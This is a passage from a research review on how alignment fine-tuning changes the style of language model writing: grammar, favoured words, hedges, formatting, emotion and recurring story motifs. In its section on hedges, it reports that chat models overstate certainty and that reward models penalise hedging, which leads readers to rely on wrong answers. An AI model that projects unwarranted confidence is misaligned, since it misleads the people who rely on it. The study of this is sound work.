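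The features that stood out in the continuation test also appeared here, so they are not a side effect of having to continue someone else's text. In all five registers, the models used more participial clauses and nominalizations than the human writers, except for the two Qwen models when they wrote stories. All the models used longer words, and most used more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs.

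Other differences depended on the register. The models used more ordinary nouns than the human texts did in conversations, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in research papers. This may be why a classifier that covered all five registers was less accurate (88.1%) than classifiers for single registers, which ranged from 92.0% for how-to articles to 98.8% for conversation. The models' texts also varied less than the human ones in four registers, but more than the human transcripts in conversation.

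Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, although Llama 3.1 8B improved a great deal on stories and news. Rewording the conversation prompt did not change the ranking of the models, and the distances under different wordings correlated at 0.985 or higher.

But the standard prompts also made every answer begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", and one of the rewordings only replaced "Certainly" with "Sure". Lin and colleagues found that a few words of assistant prose can bring a base model's predictions much closer to a chat model's. An opening like this may have pushed the models towards an assistant's register before they began a story.

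The study included no base models, so it cannot show what caused the differences. Nieth and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be one cause. Apertus, which had fewer than half as many tuning examples as Llama 3.3, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers. The two models also differ in pre-training data, architecture and preference-tuning method, so the number of examples is only one possible explanation.

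### News paragraphs by two generations of models

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, used a formal grammar, the English Resource Grammar, instead of Biber's list. Its hand-built rules give a full analysis of well-formed English sentences and reject other strings. The researchers applied it to opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* and to paragraphs that models wrote when given each article's headline and first three words. The older models were base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were chat models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o).

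They measured the diversity of grammatical constructions with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of each construction. A writer who used four constructions equally often would score 1.39. If one construction made up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score would be 0.94.

Human journalists used the most diverse constructions, followed by the older base models and then the newer chat models. The base models used more diverse lexical types (detailed word classes such as "transitive verb with a noun phrase as its object") than the journalists, but the chat models did not. The newspaper's writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so a change in journalism cannot explain the results.

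The sentences differed in simpler ways as well:

| Writers | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments | Sentences the grammar could parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 and 2025 | 22.2–22.3 | 32–33% | 12–13% | 93.4–94.8% |
| Older base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% | 96.4–97.7% |
| Newer chat models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% | 97.9–98.5% |

The chat models' sentences were longer but easier to parse, because much of the extra length came from a few regular constructions. The models often put an adjective before a noun ("historical epics") or ended a sentence with a participial phrase ("killing all on board"), and the other studies found similar patterns. Journalists used more names, measurements and reporting verbs such as "said" than the chat models did. GPT-4o produced very few quotations.

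Gude and colleagues suspect that newer models leave out names, dates and figures to avoid making false statements. If so, part of the grammatical difference comes from a difference in content. For example, replacing an official's name with "officials" removes a proper noun and also gives the reader less information.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning, since the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data and often size. The prompts also differed: the base models completed the text, while the chat models had to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of several sentences (for example, two or three). A model that has to fit a story into two or three sentences is likely to make them long.

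The two Mistral 7B models are the closest to a matched pair. They are the same size and come from the same company, but they belong to different releases and were given different prompts. The older base model averaged 18.4 tokens per sentence and the newer chat model 25.9, while the share of short sentences was 38% for the base model and 4% for the chat model.

### Denser grammar in the newest models

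Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied 14 models, including four from the Claude 5 series and three from the GPT-5.6 family. They counted features that psycholinguists associate with slow or difficult reading:

- word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection
- stacks of nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"
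- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"

To separate wording from content, a translation program turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English. The result means roughly the same but usually has more ordinary wording. If a feature becomes rarer after retranslation, the model had probably chosen it over a plainer alternative. Text from nearly all the frontier models had more rare word pairs before retranslation than after. The nine largest models also used more rare pairs and more inanimate subjects of this kind than human writers did.

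In the Olmo 3 family, these effects were larger in the chat model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model, where they were about as large as in the frontier models. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the base and chat versions showed little or no effect. Ordinary chat tuning may therefore affect these features less than reasoning training does. However, the evidence about base models comes only from school essays, and the prompts again differed. The base models received the assignment as a document ending in "Essay:", while the others received it as a request.

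Newer models do not always write denser prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of them.

Clark and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to save words because training rewards correct answers and favours short ones. They tested this by training a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for example with or without an optional "that". Reinforcement learning rewarded correct sentences and subtracted a penalty for length, with no reward term for grammar.

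Without a KL penalty to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point, any length penalty made it choose the shorter wording almost every time. For the two constructions with "that" in the training data, it omitted "that" in over 98% of cases. People use both forms, and they include "that" more often when the next words are hard to predict. The model's preference for shorter wording extended to "sure (that)" and "so (that)", which were not in the training data, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. With a KL penalty, the preference rose more gradually.

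Without a length penalty or a limit on drift, some runs ended up always choosing the short form and others never choosing it, depending only on the random seed. Reinforcement learning can apparently establish an arbitrary grammatical habit when both options earn the same reward.

The prompts were the same at every penalty strength, so the training caused the change in this experiment. But Clark and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept, and it does not show how any commercial model acquired its style.

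### How much survives the prompt problem

In their continuation test, Milička and colleagues report results only for the base model without an instruction to continue the text and the chat model with one. The difference between the models is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of tuning, because the prompts differ too. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing each model both with and without the instruction.

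*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compares eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which replied at the same 1,901 points in the same human conversations. Eberstadt counted how many grammar rules from the previous speaker's turn recurred in the reply. One such rule is that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun, as in "the paper".

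The base models reused about as many rules as the people whose replies they replaced, or slightly more. The chat models reused more than the base models in all eight pairs, and the odds that a given rule would recur were 1.56 times as high. Their replies, which were limited to 40 tokens, contained more grammatical structure, so there was more that could match. The replies also had more rules in common with turns from unrelated conversations, and once Eberstadt held the number of different rules in a reply constant, the chat models' odds were only 0.6 times those of the base models. The higher reuse therefore doesn't show that tuning teaches models to mirror the user's grammar.

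Most of the evidence therefore supports a claim about the direction of the difference, with chat models tending toward dense noun phrases and many participial clauses. They wrote this way when they continued human texts, when they worked from a description and when they had only a headline. The tasks and wordings had little in common, so no single prompt can explain the pattern. In the continuation tests, the chat models moved away from the original style even though they were told to keep it, an instruction that should have reduced the differences.

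The size of the effect is much less certain. A continuation test suits base models, so their near-human rates do not prove they could write in any register on request. The studies also do not show that chat models have lost the ability to write in registers they don't produce by default. Llama 3.1 8B wrote much more human-like stories when given a few examples, which suggests it could still write in that register to some extent.

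The dense style may also draw on patterns that the base model already had. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) studied templates, which are repeated sequences of parts of speech such as determiner, adjective, noun. They found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in the pre-training data, compared with 35% for human-written text, and that fine-tuning and RLHF did not overwrite them. The models are now old, but the finding fits the selection view. Tuning may make constructions learned in pre-training more frequent without adding new ones.

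### Grammar that is not optional

Writers can choose whether to use any of the features above, such as participial clauses. But standard English requires subject-verb agreement, so "she speak" is an error in any register. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models compute agreement in 29 languages.

They gave a model two prompts requiring the present tense of the same verb and differing only in the final pronoun, such as "I" and "he". They then copied the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from the run with the right pronoun into the run with the wrong one. If the model's prediction moved towards the right verb form, that head was important for agreement. Repeating this for every head gave a map of the relevant heads in each language. The maps were similar across languages that change the verb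 with its subject, with an average correlation of 0.59.

Gidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on five pairs of small base and tuned models, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Tuning did not consistently raise or lower the similarity between languages, whereas in BLOOM the similarity tended to increase during pre-training. They conclude that models already have this structure before tuning, and that tuning does not substantially reorganise it.

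This supports a distinction between grammatical competence, which tuning seems to leave unchanged, and how often a model uses optional constructions, which differs greatly between base and chat models. The support is indirect because the study compared the maps of different languages within each model, not the maps of a base model and its tuned version. Tuning could in principle move the computation to other heads in every language without changing the similarity between languages. The researchers also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of ability. Finally, the prompts look like conjugation tables and may not represent ordinary sentences.

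The English Resource Grammar could parse about 98% of the chat models' sentences in the news paragraphs, slightly more than for the base models and well above the figure for *The New York Times*. This rough check suggests that tuning did not damage the models' basic grammar, since damage should have made their sentences harder to parse. The newspaper's lower score does not mean that journalists make more mistakes, because the English Resource Grammar also fails on some long or unusual sentences that are grammatical.

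## Function words, hedges, favoured words and formatting

If alignment fine-tuning mainly selects a way of writing, its effects should be clearest in function words, hedges, discourse markers and formatting. Hedges and formatting do change, but in different directions in different models. The largest relative differences are in a small set of favoured words, most of which are content words and are still rare.

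### Favoured words

Many readers associate chat models with words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did. These words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and earlier abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the training data did not seem to be the source. They were also not especially common in any national variety of English that Juzek and Ward checked, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from the Nigerian English of the people who rated answers.

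They also measured how predictable 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to two versions of Llama 2. For the base model, the two sets were about equally predictable, with an entropy of 1.616 for the originals and 1.633 for the rewrites. For the chat model, the rewrites were more predictable, with an entropy of 0.886 compared with 1.051 for the originals. Tuning had apparently made Llama 2 more like ChatGPT in some respect, but the rewrites differed from the originals in much more than their use of the 21 favoured words.

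Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the vocabulary of a base and a chat model directly. They gave Llama 3.2-3B, in both versions, the first half of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and asked it to continue. Both versions received the same instruction, which removes one problem of the continuation tests described earlier. GPT-4o then deleted repeated sentences and comments to the user, leaving over two million words from each version. These are some of the words whose rates rose most:

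| Word | Base model, per million words | Chat model, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

Use of "nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the chat model still used it only once in about 19,000 words, or in roughly one continuation out of ninety. The percentage is also unreliable, because the base model's rate of 0.6 per million words is based on only one or two occurrences in its whole output. One or two more would have roughly halved the increase. The chat model's rate is more reliable because it is based on over a hundred occurrences.

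Some words in the table reflect subject matter rather than style. "Radar" appears because some of the abstracts were about radar, and the chat model stayed on topic while the base model did not. "Generalizability" may also partly reflect content, if the chat model more often added a sentence about a study's limits. But the chat model's word choice was also unusual by human standards. Of the 814 words it used significantly more often than the base model did, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written second halves.

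### How a slight preference could become a habit

Juzek and Ward suspect that raters slightly prefer answers with such words and that preference tuning turns this into a habit. To test the first part, they gave each word a score:

score = percentage increase from base to chat model / 1,000.

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Nuanced" scores about 8.3, and "revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, scores 1.16. "Of" rose by 2% and scores 0.002, so one "nuanced" adds about as much to a text's score as 4,000 uses of "of".

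The chat model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained any of the 21 notorious words, in case participants recognised them. From the rest, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, a smaller difference than a single use of "nuanced" would make.

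The study recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the high-scoring version in 52.4% of cases and the low-scoring one in 47.6%.

A chi-square test gives p < 0.01 for this result, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, with a z value of 33.2, but that value appears to test the share against zero rather than 50%. If so, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points and 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so chance could explain the preference.

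"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the theory badly. In pairs whose high-scoring version contained it, participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" now does. If so, people who have learned to recognise a chat model's vocabulary may no longer share the preferences of the raters who helped to train it.

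The second part of the theory, that training can amplify a slight preference, is sound in principle. Reward models and DPO usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference d between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If raters prefer text A to text B 52.4% of the time, the difference in reward is d = ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. RLHF and DPO both balance reward against closeness to the earlier model, with a constant β setting the weight on closeness. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of A against B by e^(d/β), which is about 2.6 when β = 0.1 and about 120 when β = 0.02. A preference too small for any rater to notice could therefore make a rare word many times more common.

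The calculation does not show that this happened to Llama, because real training usually stops short of this optimum and the 52.4% applies to whole abstracts that differ in many words. A habit may also form without a preference, since reinforcement learning in experiments by Clark and colleagues sometimes settled on one of two wordings that earned the same reward.

Besides preference tuning, the chat version of Llama also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), safety training and training to use tools. Juzek and Ward reply that none of these is known to cause overuse of words, but SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, including their vocabulary. If another chat model wrote some of those examples, Llama could have learned the favoured words from them. Comparing the separate SFT and DPO checkpoints of a model such as OLMo would help to show whether SFT or preference tuning is responsible.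 So far, the increases have been measured in only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and one kind of text.

### Function words

The 2% rise in "of" may have added more words to the text than the much larger proportional rise in "nuanced", because "of" is so common. If "of" made up 4% of the words in an abstract, a 2% rise would add 800 uses per million words, about sixteen times as many as "nuanced" gained. Such a rise would also be consistent with the dense noun phrases that chat models favour ("a reduction of pain"). However, a change in one word is weak evidence about function words as a group.

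*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) measured all of these features while testing three ways to make Qwen3-8B, already a chat model, more creative. Two of the methods, DGRPO and DARLING, used reinforcement learning to retrain the model to give answers that were good, varied and unlike its original ones. The third, creative priming, left the model's weights unchanged and trained a second model to write a short hint for each request.

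For each method, the researchers compared the proportions of different function words with those in the original model's answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the proportions are identical.

| | Original model | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-word divergence from original | 0 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
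| Average sentence length in words | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |

The rewards favoured answers that were distant from the originals, and the researchers measured that distance with embeddings. Embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning, so a model could earn some of this reward by changing its style, even though no reward explicitly targeted function words.

Albalak and colleagues take the low figure for creative priming, 0.045, as a sign that it changes what the model says more than how it says it. That is only partly convincing, because the method also made sentences much longer, which function-word proportions do not measure. Hints in the prompt shifted the answering model's function words about half as much as DGRPO did, even though the model's weights never changed. This comparison is rough, because one-line answers need different function words from full paragraphs. The measurements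 also used only one starting model and do not cover the change from a base model to its first chat version.

The change is larger when chat models revise human writing. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. When he asked the models to improve the stories while preserving their meaning, the share of function words fell by 8.4% on average, first-person pronouns by 8.6% and contractions by 31.4%. All three models reduced all three features. Asking them only to "rewrite" the stories had nearly the same effect.

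Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change across 13 features by 32%. The instruction almost stopped the loss of contractions, but it reduced the changes in function words and first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%. Users may find it easier to ask for contractions, which are easy to notice, than for a normal rate of "the" and "but".

The revisions also made authors harder to identify. Van Nuenen used Burrows's Delta to match each revision to the original story closest in style. The match was correct for 15.7% of GPT-5.4's revisions, 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, which is no better than chance. The stories average only 244 words, which is short for this method, so the differences between models are more informative than the low rates.

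These results need not conflict with the small rise in "of". Personal stories are full of pronouns, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions, and a revision that packs the same events into noun phrases uses fewer of them, though it may use "of" more often. Scientific abstracts are already dense, so a chat model has less to compress. But van Nuenen tested no base models, and he says his design cannot separate the effects of pre-training, instruction tuning and other stages. He also tested no human editors, who would probably remove some function words too if asked to improve a transcript.

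Most of these changes, such as expanding "can't" to "cannot", don't affect the claims. Van Nuenen found that the revisions stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between their embeddings, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories. But a story can lose a particular claim and still keep its overall meaning. Causal words and phrases, such as "because" and "as a result", also became less frequent. If "I left because he shouted" becomes "He shouted, and I left", the revision describes the same events but no longer states that the shouting was the reason for leaving.

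### Hedges and the confidence they express

Some early evidence suggested that preference tuning teaches models to sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine chat models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. It counted weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", which correspond roughly to Hyland's hedges and boosters.

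When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers had any marker of certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked for these markers or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, which express certainty, and 14% contained weakeners, which express doubt. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The markers therefore carried some information about accuracy, but phrases like "I'm certain" greatly overstated how likely an answer was to be right.

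Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find the origin of this pattern. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 also used more weakeners before tuning and more strengtheners afterwards, although the researchers had no separate SFT version of it.

They then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with answers that differed only in how much confidence the opening phrase expressed. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86, so this is fairly direct evidence that the reward model penalised the hedge itself.

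The datasets behind that reward model show a much weaker bias. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters seem to have disliked uncertainty more than they liked confidence. The data do not show why raters rejected the hedged answers. They may have objected to mistakes rather than the hedging, since writers and models tend to hedge when they are less likely to be right. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise hedging.

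Not all newer models hedge less. Li, Yang and colleagues found "perhaps" and "maybe" among the words that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. Models also differ in their use of downtoners such as "nearly", which GPT-4o overuses and Llama 3 underuses. Downtoners are not quite hedges. "Nearly all the patients recovered" makes a different claim from "All the patients recovered", but the speaker may be equally sure of both.

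A hedge is part of the content if removing it changes what a reader has reason to believe. The functional view assumes that such changes affect readers, and Zhou and colleagues tested this for hedges. They showed 25 Americans questions about obscure capitals with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on about 90% of answers with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" and about 90% of plain statements, but chose to look up about 90% of answers with weakeners such as "I think". Removing a hedge can therefore increase readers' reliance on an answer as much as replacing it with a strengthener.

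In a second experiment, participants saw complete answers and learned after each one whether it was correct. When confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, participants made the best choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. The errors also hurt this group's choices in the rounds without them, where it made the best choice only 86% of the time.

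A hedge is informative only if it is connected with uncertainty. If a model put "may" in every sentence, readers would learn to ignore it as a habit of style. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined how far current models are from that extreme. They gave 13 chat models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions and told them to use a marker when uncertain.

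They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times. If two of ten new answers contradicted the sentence, the confidence was 0.8. For each marker, they averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it. If "probably" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8. This method measures only whether a model uses "probably" consistently, not whether it uses the word as people do.

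Each marker's value was fairly stable within one set of questions but less stable across sets, so "probably" could indicate one level of confidence in history and another in medicine. Different markers also had similar values, so readers could learn little from a model's choice of "possibly" over "probably".

The models did seem to rank the markers consistently across question sets, but much of this consistency came from sentences without a hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as one more kind of marker. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order was always the same:

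| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, the presence of a hedge therefore carries more information than the choice of hedge, which is more like a matter of style. This applies to models told to hedge when unsure, and a model can also be consistent but wrong. Liu and Cohan tested no base models and leave the effects of SFT and RLHF on these markers to future work.

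### Formatting and em dashes

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding biased data that made up less than 1% of the total was enough to give a reward model a strong bias towards such formatting.

Training can then exploit the bias, since adding a list is usually easier than improving an answer. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in ten contains a list, all the answers are equally good, and the reward model always prefers a list. With n = 8, the chance that at least one answer has a list is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the share of selected answers with lists would rise from 10% to 57% without any change to the model. *From Lists to Emojis* found that online DPO, which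 repeatedly trains a model on its own rated answers, also exploits such biases.

Preference tuning does not always add formatting, however. In creativity experiments by Albalak and colleagues, two training methods changed the same model's formatting in opposite directions. The original Qwen3-8B used a list in 43% of its answers, compared with 86% after DARLING training and 0.5% after DGRPO. Bold text rose from 81% to 88% with DARLING and almost disappeared with DGRPO. Both methods rewarded quality, variety and distance from the original answers, but they calculated quality and variety differently and trained for different lengths of time. Details of the reward and the training can evidently determine whether a model writes in lists or in single lines.

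The one direct comparison of markdown in a base model and its chat version found less in the chat version. Markdown is the set of plain-text symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had both versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model produced 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, and the chat model produced 5 in about 9,200.

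This is weak evidence for a general claim about tuning because it comes from one pair of models and ten essays from each, and a base model asked for an essay may continue with something more like a web page. The chat model's rate is also uncertain, since in a separate test in the same study it produced 1.91 markdown features per 1,000 words of essay, over three times the rate in the direct comparison. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that base models write plain prose and tuning adds the headings. Base models learn from web pages and software documentation, which are full of markdown.

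Freeburg's main interest is the em dash, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. He argues that models learn from markdown to use dashes as structural boundaries, and that the em dash survives an instruction to avoid formatting because it is also ordinary punctuation. To test this, he asked four chat models for essays with no restrictions, then without markdown, and finally without markdown or em dashes. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words:

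| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Em dashes can be hard to suppress by prompting. GPT-4.1 kept using them even when told not to, but Claude Opus 4.6 used almost none when told only to avoid markdown. Across models, em dash use and markdown use are only loosely related. In Freeburg's larger test of 12 chat models, Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes and little markdown, while GPT-4o Mini used much more markdown and fewer than half as many em dashes. Both Llama chat models in that test used no em dashes.

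Freeburg attributes these differences mainly to fine-tuning. The Llama comparison cannot confirm this, since the base model produced only four em dashes and the chat model none. The models with the highest rates have no publicly released base versions, so differences in pre-training could also contribute. Human writing can also have a high rate, as eight published essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words.

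Em dash use also depends on the task. GPT-5.4 used few em dashes in essays, but when van Nuenen had it and two other models revise personal stories, all three added dashes. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

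## Whether subject matter, emotion and opinion change too

Most studies that measure subject matter, emotion or opinion directly find that alignment fine-tuning changes them too, at least in what a model typically writes. These changes don't follow from the grammatical ones, since a chat model could use more participial clauses than its base model and still tell the same stories and take the same positions. Typical output also may not show everything a model can write. A base model may be able to write the chat model's content but rarely do so, and a chat model may keep abilities that it now shows only when asked.

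### Stories continued at four stages of training

Li and colleagues gave OLMo's base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website that publishes fiction without editorial review. They measured style and two things closer to content.

The distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring sentences measures how far the subject moves from one to the next. The embeddings used here represent meaning instead of style. A continuation's unevenness is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. It is high for a story that stays on one scene and then cuts to another, and low for one whose subject moves by a similar amount with every sentence.

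The other is emotion. A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers group into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
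| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

(The style figures differ from those of the prompt experiment described earlier, which Li and colleagues calculated on a matched set of stories.)

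The final model's average jump is slightly larger than that of human writers, 1.167 against 1.133, so it does not stick to its subject more closely than they do, but its jumps vary less. In one story from outside *The New Yorker*, friends are drinking in a pub shortly before an election. The human writer cuts from that evening to election day, whereas the RLVR model stays in the pub while the friends plan a street party. Skipping to another day is a decision about what to narrate, so this measure reflects some content as well as rhythm.

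The base model's text also differs from human writing. In its *New Yorker* continuations, conflict was more than twice as common as in the originals, neutral sentences were less than half as common, and style varied six times as much from story to story. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because web text contains too much emotionally charged writing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the base model's share of conflict was close to the human share for the workshop stories (12.2% against 11.2%) and for StoryStar (9.7% against 9.9%). The researchers also sampled at a fairly high temperature of 1.2, which probably disrupts a base model more than a chat model.

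The change of prompt between base and SFT accounted for most of the drop in style variation on these stories, but it explains much less of the drop in emotion. When the base model was given the continuation instruction, its combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% for the SFT model. Between SFT and DPO, with the prompt unchanged, surprise and curiosity fell by almost half. RLVR then changed little.

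Tuning also made the emotional tone less dependent on the source. In the human texts, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41.0% of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% on StoryStar. In the RLVR model's continuations, the shares were 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. A model that matched its register to the text it was continuing would have kept more of the difference between sources.

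Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and chat models from three other families. These are the combined shares of conflict, surprise and curiosity for *The New Yorker*, where the human figures vary because the sets of stories do:

| Family | Human | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |

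The chat model's share was lower than the base model's for every family and every source of stories. OLMo fell far below the human level, but none of these chat models did. On the workshop and StoryStar stories, all three stayed above it, and Llama's chat model had more than twice the human share. Unevenness also fell in every comparison, though by only 0.001 in two of Gemma's. There is therefore fairly broad evidence that tuning reduces emotion relative to the base model, but the evidence that it makes fiction flatter than human fiction comes mostly from OLMo. The comparisons in the other families also mix the effect of training with that of the prompt.

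### Whether emotion is content or register

These two invented sentences report nearly the same events:

- "Get out!" she yelled, and slammed the door behind him.
- She asked him to leave and closed the door after him.

A classifier would probably label the first sentence as conflict and the second as neutral. If tuning only replaced sentences like the first with sentences like the second, much of the change would be in how the story is told, although readers of the second version would also miss a fact of the story, that she was angry. Tuning could also lower the share of conflict by producing stories in which nobody quarrels, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases.

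Some examples from Li and colleagues look like changes of content, including different facts about a character. In one workshop story, a painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to spill into real life. The base model continues with dread ("Something was terribly wrong"), while the RLVR model has him sit up feeling "strangely refreshed". But the researchers chose the examples to illustrate their averages, so they do not show how often this happens.

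The mix of emotions is better evidence. Between SFT and RLVR, surprise, curiosity and conflict fell, but sadness rose from 9.0% to 10.9% and fear and nervousness from 8.6% to 10.3%. If tuning only toned down the language, all strong emotions should have become rarer, so the later training seems to favour some emotions over others. However, the classifier might also label a quieter account of a quarrel as sad. It is imprecise, and in a test it found only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such errors affect human and model text alike, so they are more likely to shrink the gaps between the two than to create them.

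### Lighthouses and rivers

Subject matter is easier to separate from register, since no situation requires a story to include a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and the name Elias in 26.5%. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

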